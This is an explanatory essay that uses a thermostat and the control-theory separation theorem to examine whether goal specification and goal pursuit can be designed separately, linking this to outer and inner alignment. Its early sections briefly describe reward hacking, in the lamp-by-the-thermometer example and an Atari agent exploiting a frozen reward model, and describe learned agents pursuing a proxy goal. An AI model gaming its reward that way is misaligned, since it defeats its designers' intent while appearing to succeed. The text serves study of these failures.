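# When Goal Specification and Goal Pursuit Can Be Designed Separately

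## Stating a goal and pursuing it as two design problems

Anyone who builds a machine that acts on its own has two jobs. Goal specification is stating what people want from the machine in a form that the machine, or a process that trains it, can use, usually a numerical score. Goal pursuit is choosing actions that score well. Engineers often treat the two jobs as separate, writing down the score first and building the machine afterwards. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, similarly divide their problem into "outer" and "inner" alignment.

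Designing a goal separately from its pursuit might produce a worse system than designing them together. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as aircraft and boilers, has an exact result for a related division. Its separation theorem gives conditions under which an engineer can independently design the part that estimates a system's state and the part that controls it, and still get the best possible whole. Control theorists also know in detail where the theorem fails. This makes it a useful model for thinking about goals and their pursuit, as long as one remembers that it separates estimation from control.

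### A thermostat as an agent

A thermostat should keep a living room at 20 degrees without wasting fuel. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making sequences of decisions, the thermostat is an agent and the house is its environment. Once an hour the agent receives an observation (the thermometer reading) and takes an action (a setting of the heater). Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the history of readings and settings. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the sum of those numbers over the day is the return. Draughts and thermometer errors differ from day to day, so the return does too. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes.

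Let x be the room's departure from 20 degrees, and u the number of degrees the heater adds in the next hour, so that the departure an hour later is x + u. For the last hour of the day, take the reward to be

−(x + u)² − r·u²

where r is the price of heat relative to discomfort. Suppose the room stands at 18 degrees, so that x = −2. With r = 1 the best action is to add one degree, half of what is missing. With r = 3 heat is dearer, and the best action is to add half a degree. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, solves the same model over many steps. The best policy corrects a fraction p/(r + p) of the departure at each step, where p measures what a leftover error will cost in the time remaining. The target of 20 degrees, the price r and the squares are goal specification. The fraction is goal pursuit, and it follows from the specification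 by calculation.

So far we have assumed that the thermostat measures the temperature exactly. Suppose instead that its thermometer is sometimes wrong. The true temperature is then a hidden state, and the agent has to act on a belief state, which is the probability distribution over everything unobserved, given all observations and actions so far. For example, suppose the room is equally likely to be at 18 or 20 degrees, and the thermometer shows the correct value four times in five. If it shows 18, the probability that the room is at 18 rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

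The agent can score each action by averaging the reward over its belief. At r = 1, leaving the heater off earns −4 if the room is at 18 and 0 if it is at 20, while adding one degree earns −2 in both cases. Both actions averaged −2 before the reading, but leaving the heater off now averages −3.2, so adding one degree is better. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) describes the general method, which turns a partly hidden problem into a fully observed one by treating the belief as the state and using the averaged rewards.

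### Outer and inner alignment

An engineer can calculate a thermostat's policy, but a large neural network's policy is learned. Designers pick an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the network scores well on it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes this method as specifying an outcome, rewarding the model for achieving it, and letting the model learn how. The objective is a measurable proxy for what the designers really want, and the paper calls any remaining gap between the two the "alignment problem".

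A second gap can arise because the trained network may not pursue the proxy either. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named both gaps. It calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects networks the base objective. Training may produce a network that itself searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by some internal standard. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer (the paper takes *mesa* from the Greek for "below"), and its internal standard is the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, and the inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

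In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either, and nobody can tell which from its training score. If it heads for the red objects, inner alignment failed, but outer alignment was fine because the reward for reaching doors was exactly what the designers meant. A learned thermostat could fail in much the same way. If its training data came only from winter, when the room was cold whenever it was dark outside, it might turn on the heat in response to darkness and overheat the house on summer nights.

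Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" narrowly, for a problem that arises only in networks that run an internal search. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching, so it has no mesa-objective to align. They also allow that designers might prevent mesa-optimizers altogether, in which case the inner problem would not need solving. Other writers often use the term more broadly, to ask whether the trained agent pursues the training objective, including in situations absent from its training. The broad sense is better for questions about separate design, because the thermostat that heats when it is dark is equally wrong whether or not it plans.

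The inner/outer distinction is now one of several ways to divide up the field, as *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) records, and the meanings of the two terms have sometimes shifted. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) applies them to classifiers, using "outer" for learning probabilities and "inner" for turning those probabilities into predictions.

Engineers have practical reasons to like the split. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a research programme on a version of it. The paper proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback until it captures what the user intends, and training an agent by reinforcement learning to score well with that model. Learning what to achieve is then separate from learning how to achieve it. One team can work on the reward model while another works on the agent, and the second team can plug a more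 capable agent into the existing set-up. Testers can examine the reward model and the agent's policy separately to find out which needs fixing. Users also have less work to do, because they judge outcomes, which Leike and colleagues assume is easier for many tasks than producing the right behaviour, and they do not have to judge every one of the agent's interactions.

Separating the two problems could also replace one large proof with two smaller ones. Leike and colleagues give the easier one, which shows that a correct specification exists in principle. If the set of histories that count as acceptable behaviour is not empty, there is a reward function whose every optimal policy stays inside the set with probability 1. This function rewards the agent every few steps, and only if its history belongs to the set. But the result covers only optimal policies, and the harder proof is showing that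 a real agent comes close to optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that even with the right reward function, an agent may explore too little or its training may stall. They use the term "reward-result gap" for the resulting mismatch between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be optimising.

### Three meanings of "designed separately"

People who say that two halves of a system "can be designed separately" may mean any of three things, and one can be true of a system while the other two are false.

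The most modest claim is *sufficiency*: each half has its own correctness condition, and if both halves meet their conditions, the whole is correct. For alignment, the claim would be that an agent does what its designers want if it has the right objective and pursues it. Control theory has a clear example in stability, which Lee distinguishes from optimality. Suppose a thermostat's controller would bring the room to a set temperature if it knew the true temperature, and its estimator's errors shrink to zero. In a linear system without noise, the thermostat will then also bring the room to that temperature when the controller acts on the estimates. The result guarantees only stability, so a thermostat with a slow estimator can meet both conditions and still leave the room cold all morning.

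*No loss* is a stronger requirement, and it is what control theorists mean by separation when they speak of optimal designs. An engineer optimises each half alone, and the combined result is as good as the best pair that could have been designed jointly. According to *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018), the practical attraction is that one can solve the estimation problem optimally and then build an optimal controller on its output.

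Goals and their pursuit can easily fail this test. Suppose the only heater on the market always stops one degree short of its target. A household that wants 20 degrees and honestly specifies 20 gets 19. An engineer designing the goal and its pursuit together would have specified 21. Sufficiency doesn't help the household, because the heater never meets its own condition. *Misaligned by Design* describes a related effect in classifiers, where incentives that match people's objectives in theory may not be the best ones for training the machine.

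There is also *tolerance*, which means that a small error in one half does only a little harm to the whole. In practice this may matter most, since nobody gets either half exactly right. The usual measure is regret, which is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best achievable return. A thermostat tolerates small errors in its target temperature. Suppose heat is free and the designers write 20.5 where they meant 20. A perfect controller keeps the room half a degree too warm, and the regret is 0.5², or 0.25, per hour. If the target is off by only 0.1 degrees, the regret is 0.01 per hour.

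A more serious mistake is to reward a thermometer reading near 20 when the designers want a room near 20. In ordinary use the two agree to within a fraction of a degree, so the mistake looks trivial. But suppose the price of fuel is put back and the agent can control a small lamp beside the thermometer. The best policy for the stated reward may then be to light the lamp and leave the heater off while the room freezes. Scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want is called reward hacking.

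Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model, the best from several runs, and trained a new agent from scratch to score well on it. The agent's score according to the model rose while its score in the game plummeted. A reward model with only small errors in the situations its designers have examined can still have large errors in the situations an agent seeks out.

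### What the separation theorem separates

The separation theorem separates state estimation from control, which is a different division from outer and inner alignment, so it does not support splitting alignment that way. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, state the principle as the decoupling, in certain cases, of optimal control and state estimation, and their problem takes the cost to be minimised as given from the start. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes the two parts as functions. An estimation policy maps the information received so far to a probability distribution over states, and an actuation policy maps that distribution to an action. In the thermostat, the estimation policy works out how warm the room probably is, and the actuation policy works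 out how much heat to add.

According to Lee, the engineer computes the controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to a departure) from the dynamics of the system and the weights in the cost, and the estimator's gain (how strongly it reacts to a surprising reading) from the dynamics, the sensor and the noise. A rise in fuel prices therefore changes only the controller, and a better thermometer changes only the estimator. Because the goal enters through the controller's design, the theorem gives no reason to think that one person could choose the cost and another the controller without consulting each other. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the cost is the right one, since the controller and estimator can be designed separately whether the thermostat is meant to hold the room at an uncomfortable 30 degrees or at 20.

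The theorem becomes relevant to goals when the agent has to estimate its goal. Suppose the thermostat has no fixed target. The household prefers either 19 or 22 degrees, and the agent must infer which from how often somebody turns the dial. The preferred temperature is now a hidden quantity, and the belief state covers both it and the room temperature. Inferring the goal is then estimation in the control theorist's sense, so we can ask whether the agent can first estimate the preference and then act on the estimate without losing performance. The answer depends on whether the theorem's conditions still hold, and treating the preference as a hidden state does not guarantee that they do.

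Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. The paper applies the separation principle to a toy linear model of training, in which the network's parameters are the hidden state and a noisy performance or safety score is the observation. Even in that model, the target score is an input that someone fixed beforehand.

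## The separation theorem and why it holds

The best-known separation theorem covers the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and some noise (linear), the costs are squares (quadratic), and the noise follows bell curves (Gaussian). The best controller computes the average value of the hidden state given everything observed so far, then acts as if that average were the true state. An engineer can tune the first step without knowing the cost, and the second without knowing how noisy the sensors are.

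Most of the proof is school algebra, except for a step showing that the controller's actions do not affect the size of its estimation errors. The theorem depends on this step.

### The thermostat as an LQG problem

The thermostat has to change a little to fit. It now runs for many hours, draughts disturb the room, and the machine it controls can cool as well as heat, because a heater that stops at zero is not linear. As before, x is the room's departure from 20 degrees and u the number of degrees added in an hour. With x′ for the departure an hour later,

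x′ = x + u + w

y = x + v

where w is the draught, y is the thermometer reading (also as a departure from 20) and v is the thermometer's error. Both kinds of noise average zero. They are independent of each other and from one hour to the next, and nothing the thermostat does affects them. Write W and V for their variances, which here are the average values of w² and v². Each hour costs x² + r·u², where r is again the price of heating or cooling relative to discomfort, and the final temperature costs another x². The engineer wants the policy with the lowest expected total.

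The Stanford lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) state the general problem for systems with many state variables, actuators and sensors. Matrices replace the numbers, but the argument is the same.

### Completing the square

Heat added now affects every later hour, so the calculation works backwards from the end. Suppose that a departure of x′ at the start of the next hour will cost p′·x′² from then on. (At the very end p′ = 1.) Leaving the draught aside for a moment, this hour's cost plus everything after it is

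x² + r·u² + p′·(x + u)²

and completing the square turns this into

p·x² + (r + p′)·(u + k·x)², with k = p′/(r + p′) and p = 1 + r·k.

The first term does not contain u. The second is never negative and is zero when u = −k·x, so the best action corrects a fraction k of the departure, and the cost from this hour on is p·x². This cost has the same form as the one assumed for the next hour, so the same calculation works for every earlier hour. With r = 1, the fraction is 1/2 in the last hour, 3/5 in the hour before and 8/13 in the hour before that, and it soon settles near 0.618.

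The draught adds p′·W to the expected cost, whatever the thermostat does, because w averages zero and is independent of x and u. When we add up all the hours, the terms in p·x² cancel in pairs, since each hour begins where the previous one ended. What remains is an exact formula for the expected cost of any policy at all:

p₀·E[x₀²] + Σ p′·W + Σ (r + p′)·E[(u + k·x)²]

Here E is the expected value, Σ is the sum over the hours, and the subscript 0 marks the first hour. No policy can change the first two terms. A thermostat with exact temperature readings could make the third term zero by choosing u = −k·x, but ours does not have the exact value of x.

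Let x̂ be the mean of x under the thermostat's belief state, and let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Then u + k·x equals (u + k·x̂) + k·e. Squaring this produces a cross term, 2k·(u + k·x̂)·e, which averages zero. Once the history is given, u and x̂ are definite numbers, while e still averages zero because x̂ is the mean. So the last sum splits into two:

Σ (r + p′)·E[(u + k·x̂)²] + Σ (r + p′)·k²·E[e²]

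The total now consists of a starting-temperature term, a noise term due to draughts, a control term and an estimation-error term. Choosing u = −k·x̂ makes the control term zero.

The estimation-error term does not depend on the policy, because the choice of u has no influence on future errors. If it did, and a burst of heat made later estimates more accurate, the best thermostat might accept a worse control term in exchange. *Linear Quadratic Problems*, a chapter of course notes from Polytechnique Montréal, reaches the same step by a slightly different route and points out that the effect of u on future errors is not clear at first.

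### Why known inputs cancel

Imagine two identical houses with the same draughts and the same thermometer errors, hour by hour. In the first house the thermostat follows any policy you like, and in the second the machine stays off. Because the system is linear, the two temperatures differ by exactly the heat that the first thermostat has added so far. Call this total U, and mark the quantities in the idle house with a tilde:

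x = x̃ + U and y = ỹ + U

The thermostat can compute U exactly from its own past settings, so its estimate of x is its estimate of x̃ plus U. When we subtract the estimate of x from its true value, U cancels, so the estimation error is the same for the heated house as for the idle house.

The thermostat estimates x̃ from the history of the heated house, which its policy shaped, so some sequence of settings might make the readings reveal more about the draughts. To rule this out and complete the step, we have to show that the history of the heated house contains exactly the same information as the readings from the idle one.

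Subtracting U from the heated house's readings gives the idle house's readings, ỹ = y − U. Someone who has only the idle house's readings but knows the policy can also recover the heated house's readings. The first reading is the same in both houses because no machine has run yet. The policy converts that reading into the first setting. Adding this setting to the idle house's second reading gives the heated house's second reading, which the policy converts into the second setting, and so on. Each record can be computed from the other, so both support the same estimate of x̃, and the thermostat makes the same estimation errors as it would with the machine switched off.

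Suppose two rooms start at 18 degrees and both thermometers show 19. The first room's thermostat adds 1 degree and the second's adds 5. A draught then cools each room by half a degree, and the next readings are both 0.3 too high. The rooms are at 18.5 and 22.5, and the thermometers show 18.8 and 22.8. Each thermostat subtracts the heat it added and gets 17.8. Although the second room is four degrees warmer, both thermostats use the same two numbers, 19 and 17.8, to estimate the same unknowns, so their estimates are wrong by the same amount.

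The policy can affect only the control term, and u = −k·x̂ reduces that term to zero, so no other policy does better, which completes the proof. The cancellation requires that what the thermostat's actions add is known exactly and that the noise does not depend on them. It would fail if the heater's strength were uncertain, or if the thermometer became less accurate whenever the heater ran. It does not require Gaussian noise, a point Polytechnique Montréal stresses, but x̂ is usually harder to compute without that assumption.

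### A loop that early proofs overlooked

We could rebuild the heated house's history one hour at a time because each setting affects only later readings. Continuous time has no such separate steps. The action at each moment depends on the readings up to that moment, which in turn depend on the actions up to that moment. Georgiou and Lindquist attribute the subject's difficulty to this circular dependence.

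Georgiou and Lindquist report that a common mistake in the early literature was to do only the first half of the step above. Early writers noticed that the control drops out of the error and concluded that the size of the error does not depend on the control, without checking whether the information behind the estimate does. Several textbooks tried to derive the continuous case from the discrete one by shrinking the time steps. According to Georgiou and Lindquist, that argument is circular too, unless somebody first proves that the information is the same with and without control.

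A small example in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) shows that some textbook definitions allow a control that would perform superbly but that nobody could build. In the example, the only observation is a record of the controller's own actions, so the controller can learn nothing about the noise. But these definitions allow any control that can be computed from the observations it produces. A control equal to the noise qualifies, because the controller's own actions carry the noise into the observations.

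Work on the theorem has largely been about settling which policies to allow. Mitter (1996), in *Filtering and Stochastic Control*, credits the first solutions, for somewhat special cases, to Florentin, Joseph and Kushner. Joseph worked in discrete time and published with Tou in 1961. Mitter calls Wonham's 1968 treatment the definitive one. Wonham allowed costs that are not quadratic, and nonlinear policies as long as a small change in the estimate never causes a disproportionate change in the action. His treatment required many technical assumptions, including that there be as many sensor readings as state variables, which Georgiou and Lindquist consider a serious restriction. Lindquist (1973), in *On Feedback Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, allowed every policy for which the problem makes sense, and found the best one by first solving a problem with no feedback loop.

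Georgiou and Lindquist later proposed a test closer to how engineers think. They admit a policy only if, for every possible course of the noise, the feedback loop has exactly one solution, and that solution never depends on the future. Even a loop of ordinary parts can violate the second condition. Suppose a component's output is its input plus a delayed copy of its input, and the sum of this output and an outside signal is fed back as the input. The equations then have only one solution, and it depends on the future, because the component's input is always minus the value that the outside signal will have one delay later.

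For the policies that pass the test, the controlled and uncontrolled readings contain the same information, as they did in the two houses. The theorem follows, and the familiar linear controller is the only optimal one among the admitted policies, linear or not. But the test excludes some policies whose equations have a unique solution with probability one, and it can be hard to tell whether a given policy passes.

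### The gains in numbers

With Gaussian noise, the thermostat's belief about the temperature is a bell curve, so its mean and variance describe it completely. The Kalman filter, a standard method from around 1960, updates both every hour. It first predicts the new temperature as x̂ + u, and adds W to the variance of its belief to allow for the draught. Call the result s. When the reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the reading:

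new estimate = prediction + L·(reading − prediction), with L = s/(s + V)

The variance then falls to L·V. If the thermometer is very accurate, L is close to 1 and the filter's estimate is close to the reading. If it is poor, L is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the prediction. Neither the readings nor the settings appear in the formulas for s and L, so an engineer can calculate every value of L before switching the thermostat on.

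Over a long run, the control gain k = p/(r + p) settles where p² = p + r, and with W = 1 the filter gain L settles where s² = s + V. The two equations have the same form, so when r = V = 1 both have the solution 1.618, and both gains are 1/1.618, or about 0.618. The gains are equal only because the control penalty r and the sensor noise V happen to be equal here.

Suppose the thermostat estimates that the room is 2 degrees too cold. It adds 0.618 × 2, or 1.236 degrees, and predicts a departure of −0.764. The next reading is 0.236 degrees above the target, which is one degree higher than predicted, so the filter raises its estimate by 0.618, to −0.146. Although the reading is slightly too warm, the estimate implies that the room is probably still slightly too cold, so the thermostat adds another 0.09 degrees.

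The formulas also give the average cost per hour. Draughts contribute p·W, or 1.618, and would do so even if the thermostat had a perfect thermometer. Estimation errors contribute their variance, L·V = 0.618, multiplied by (r + p)·k², which is 1 here. The total is about 2.236.

Now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Control gain k | Filter gain L | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1, W = 1, V = 1) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 2.236 |
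| Price of control doubled (r = 2) | 0.5 | 0.618 | 2.618 |
| Sensor noise doubled (V = 2) | 0.618 | 0.5 | 2.618 |
| Both doubled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Half of any departure fades by itself each hour | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.21 |

When control is penalized more heavily, only the control gain changes, and when the thermometer gets less accurate, only the filter gain changes. The last row describes a house whose temperature drifts back towards 20 degrees by itself, so that x′ = x/2 + u + w. Both gains change, because the controller and the filter both rely on a model of how the temperature behaves. Stanford gives the same pattern for matrices. Different people can design the controller and the filter separately, provided they use the same model.

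Separation also requires both the estimator and the controller to be optimal. Suppose an installer leaves out the filter, so the controller uses each raw reading as if it were the true temperature. With the control gain still at 0.618, the average cost rises from 2.236 to 2.618. Lowering the gain to about 0.41 reduces it to 2.26. The best control gain now depends on the thermometer, which the theorem rules out when the estimator is optimal. The proof fails at the cross term because a raw reading is not the mean of the thermostat's belief, so its error does not average zero given the history. An engineer who has to use a poor estimator may therefore do better with a controller that would be wrong for a good one.

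### Where the goal enters

The backward calculation uses the cost weights at every hour, so someone who did not know what the household wanted could complete the filter but could not choose the control gain for any hour. Even in the problem where separation works best, a designer has to know the goal to design how it is pursued.

An engineer can tune a filter for a given sensor without knowing the cost, but has to know it to decide how much a sensor is worth. Replacing a thermometer of variance 2 with one of variance 1 saves about 0.38 per hour. If the household cares twice as much about both discomfort and heat, the ratio of the two weights stays the same, so neither gain changes, but the better thermometer now saves about 0.76 per hour.

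### Three claims that people run together

People use "the separation principle" for several different claims. The LQG problem satisfies all of them, which makes them easy to confuse.

*Certainty equivalence* is the most demanding. It means that the best action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if the current estimate were true. In the thermostat, k is the gain that would be best with a perfect thermometer, and x̂ replaces x. The idea came from economics. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit the term to Herbert Simon in 1956 and add that Henri Theil had a similar result in 1954. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) gives conditions under which a policy maker planning over several periods can find the best first step by setting every unknown to its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe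 the result as a two-step procedure: find the best plan under perfect foresight, then substitute the best forecasts for the unknown future values. They show that a decision maker who distrusts the model can keep the first step and change only the forecasts.

Replacing unknowns with their means is ambiguous because the result depends on how the unknowns are described. Suppose a random quantity a is 1 or 9 with equal probability, so its mean is 5. The same system can be described using b, the square root of a, which is 1 or 3. The mean of b is 2, and squaring that gives 4. van de Water and Willems used an example of this kind to show that, under the usual definition, whether a system is certainty equivalent can depend on how it is written down. They proposed averaging the actions instead. The action at each moment is the average, given the observations, of the action that would be best if all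 the noise, past and future, were known. A thermostat that could foresee draughts would heat the room in advance. Since future draughts average zero whatever the readings have been, that part of the action averages to zero and −k·x̂ remains. Uncertainty still makes control worse, as the 2.236 shows, but it does not change the rule for acting.

*Separation* of the estimator from the controller can still hold when certainty equivalence fails. Suppose the pipes burst if the room gets too cold, while a room that is too warm is only unpleasant. The thermostat should then aim a little above the target, with a larger margin if its thermometer is poor. The filter doesn't change, and the controller still needs only x̂ from it each hour. But the engineer has to know how accurate the filter is to choose the margin, so only the filter can still be designed independently. Wonham's theorem, which allowed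 non-quadratic costs, was about separation in this sense.

*Belief-state sufficiency* is far more general. For any system and any cost, a single controller that remembers everything it has observed can act optimally using only its belief state. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* also calls this the separation principle, and gives an example in which it holds but certainty equivalence does not. A machine is in good or bad condition, a repair costs 5, and running a bad machine for one more period costs 50. In the final period, the controller needs to know only the probability that the machine is bad, and should repair it whenever that probability exceeds 5/50, or 0.1. Suppose the probability is 0.2. A controller that treated the likelier condition as certain would leave the machine alone, at an expected cost of 10, when a repair would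 cost 5, so certainty equivalence fails.

This general fact also saves much less work than the LQG theorem does. It allows an engineer to compute beliefs without knowing the cost, but it doesn't show how to act on them. In the LQG problem, one multiplication gives the best action for any belief. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* points out that, in general, finding the best action for every possible belief can be as hard as solving the original problem without any split.

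## Actions that change what can be learned

The separation theorem depended on the thermostat's actions having no influence on how accurately it could estimate the temperature. A small change to the heater breaks this condition. Suppose the installer may have connected it backwards, so that a setting of one degree is equally likely to add a degree or take one away. The average effect of any setting is then zero. A certainty-equivalent thermostat treats this average as the true effect, calculates that the heater does nothing, and leaves it off however cold the room gets. While the heater is off, the readings contain no information about the wiring, though running it for an hour would probably show which way it is connected.

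Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, described this situation around 1960. A controller that faces an uncertain system has to both steer it and probe it, disturbing it to learn how it responds. He called this dual control. An action has a dual effect if it influences both the state and the accuracy of later estimates. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) distinguished passively adaptive policies, which learn from whatever readings arrive, from actively adaptive ones, which choose actions partly for the readings they will produce.

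In principle, an agent that plans over its belief states gets the balance right automatically, because its calculation includes the value of knowing more later. That calculation is usually far too large to carry out, so control theorists have looked for conditions under which an agent can ignore probing and still act optimally.

### A probe that pays for itself

The trade-off is easiest to see in a model that Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use because it has almost nothing else in it. An agent wants its input u to match an unknown, fixed number θ. After each input it sees

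y = θ·u + e

where e is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The cost in each period is (u − θ)², which the agent does not observe. If its belief about θ is a bell curve with mean m and variance P, then

expected cost this period = (u − m)² + P

variance after the reading = P/(1 + P·u²)

The certainty-equivalent input, u = m, minimises the first expression. The second expression falls as |u| grows, because a larger input makes θ easier to distinguish from the noise.

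Suppose the agent starts with m = 0 and P = 1. The certainty-equivalent input is 0, so the reading is pure noise and the belief doesn't change. Every period is therefore the same, with a loss of 1 per period and 4 over four periods.

If the agent sets u = 1 in the first period instead, its loss is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance falls to 1/2. It can then use its current estimate as its input in each later period, with a loss of at most 1/2 per period. The total loss over four periods is therefore at most 2 + 3 × 1/2 = 3.5. The actual total is lower because the new estimate is almost certainly not zero, so the later inputs reduce the variance further.

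How much probing is worthwhile depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. Over a hundred periods, a first input of 3 raises the first period's cost to 10 and cuts the variance to 1/10, so the total cost is at most 19.9, compared with 100 without probing. Over two periods, no probe lowers the total, because an input of u adds u² to the first period's cost and saves only u²/(1 + u²) in the second.

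The agent gets completely stuck only because its estimate is exactly zero. With a prior mean of 0.5, the certainty-equivalent input would be 0.5, and the variance would fall to 0.8 even though the agent did not plan to learn. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) calls this accidental learning. Such learning explains why certainty equivalence often does reasonably well in systems where it is not optimal.

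### The 1974 theorem and its repair

Bar-Shalom and Tse's 1974 theorem covers systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, like the LQG problem, but allows the measurement to be any function of the state and some noise. The control has *no dual effect of second order* if the variance of the estimation error, given the history, does not depend on past inputs. With several state variables, the condition applies to the whole covariance matrix. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that certainty equivalence holds for all choices of the cost weights if and only if the control has this property.

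The "if" half follows from the formula for the thermostat's total cost, because when inputs cannot change the estimation errors, only the control term is left to minimise.

The "only if" half is false. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found the faulty step in Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof almost fifty years later. If certainty equivalence holds for every penalty on control, then either today's input has no influence on the cost of later errors, or the certainty-equivalent input also minimises that cost. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second case because the certainty-equivalent input changes with today's penalty on control, while the cost of later errors does not. But when the estimate is exactly on target, the certainty-equivalent input does not change either, because it is zero whatever the penalty.

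Their counterexample uses this exception. In thermostat terms, the thermometer shows nothing in the first hour, and in the second it shows only whether the room is above or below the target. The departure from the target starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the draught adds 1 to the variance. If the thermostat does nothing, the departure in the second hour has variance 2, and the reading cuts this to 0.73. If the thermostat adds two degrees first, the reading will probably be "above", so it carries less information, and the average variance after it is 1.41. The input therefore affects how much can be learned. But doing nothing is best for both learning and control, so certainty equivalence is optimal despite the dual effect.

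Derpich and Yüksel also weakened the condition in the true half of the theorem. The original definition compares every possible sequence of inputs, even those no sensible policy would produce. Suppose a thermometer is exact within a certain range of temperatures and noisy outside it, and draughts are never strong enough to push a well-controlled room out of that range. An enormous burst of heat would still make the readings worse, so the control has a dual effect by the original definition. The weaker condition requires only that the average squared errors be the same for all policies in some set that contains an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. This is enough to guarantee that the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal. The condition also holds trivially whenever that policy is optimal, because the set can then contain it alone. The condition is useful when an engineer can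 identify a suitable larger set, such as all policies that keep the room within the thermometer's range, without already knowing which policy is best.

How engineers divide the design work can also create or remove a dual effect. Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, consider a sensor that can send only a few symbols to the controller. In one example, the state starts at 2, and one step later the sensor reports only whether it is below −1.6, above 1.6 or in between. Nearly all the cost comes from how far the state is from zero at the end, one step after the report. The certainty-equivalent first input is −1.33, which moves the expected state to 0.67, where the report will probably be "in between". The best first input is about −0.5. It leaves the expected state near 1.5, close to a boundary, where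 the report is more informative, and lowers the expected cost from about 0.85 to 0.73.

In that example the boundaries are fixed. Rabi and colleagues prove that if an engineer can design the sensor's coding rule and the controller together, without restrictions on either, certainty equivalence is optimal again. The best coding rule removes the effect of past inputs before sorting the state into bands, much as the thermostat subtracted the heat it had already added. A controller may therefore need to probe when its sensor is fixed in advance, but not when the two are designed together.

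### From future errors to future costs

In the model y = θ·u + e, every non-zero input changes the variance, so the classical condition never holds. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to care about the variance unless it affects future cost, so they place the condition on the expected future cost.

Write J(m, P) for the cost of all later periods, given the belief the agent will have then. Consider the family

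J = m² + λ·P

where λ is the weight on uncertainty. Suppose an input will reduce the variance by η. The new estimate is not predictable in advance, and its own variance is exactly η, because whatever uncertainty the reading removes from θ shows up as movement in the estimate. The expected future cost is therefore

m² + η + λ·(P − η)

If λ = 1, the two η terms cancel and the input does not affect the expected future cost. The certainty-equivalent input is then the best one for this period, even though it affects the accuracy of later estimates. If λ is greater than 1, the agent does better by using an input larger than the certainty-equivalent one to learn more.

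The case λ = 1 is special because m² + P is the average of θ² under the agent's belief, and learning about θ does not change what θ² is expected to be. Wang and colleagues show that, for sufficiently well-behaved functions J, the same holds in general. The input has no influence on the expected future cost, at any belief, exactly when J is the average over the belief of a cost that depends on θ alone. In other words, knowing θ would not be expected to save the agent anything later. They also give a test that uses only derivatives:

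∂J/∂P = ½ · ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation from physics, with variance in place of time. The four-period example fails the test. After the first input, three periods remain, and they would cost 3P if the agent learned nothing more. The left side of the equation is then 3 and the right side is 0.

The new condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-period version of the example, the expected future cost is 1/(1 + u²), which depends on the input, yet u = 0 is the best first input. The result is also narrower than the 1974 theorem in one respect, because it concerns a single period of one simple model, with J taken as given. Wang and colleagues leave open when certainty equivalence is optimal for a whole sequence of periods.

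| If this holds | does this follow? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No dual effect of second order | Certainty equivalence is optimal | Yes, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, with any sensor |
| Certainty equivalence is optimal for all cost weights | No dual effect of second order | No: the above-or-below thermometer is a counterexample |
| Average squared errors are equal across a set of policies that includes an optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one | Certainty equivalence is optimal | Yes, in the same setting as the first row |
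| The current input has no influence on expected future cost | The certainty-equivalent input is best this period | Yes, in the model y = θ·u + e, if that input also minimises the current cost |
| The certainty-equivalent input is best this period | The current input has no influence on expected future cost | No: the two-period example is a counterexample |

### When the sensor depends on the state

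A dual effect can arise without an unknown parameter or a crude sensor if the variance of the sensor noise depends on the state. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, makes only this change to the LQG model. Many real instruments behave this way. A radio signal gets noisier as its source moves away, and a camera is less useful in the dark.

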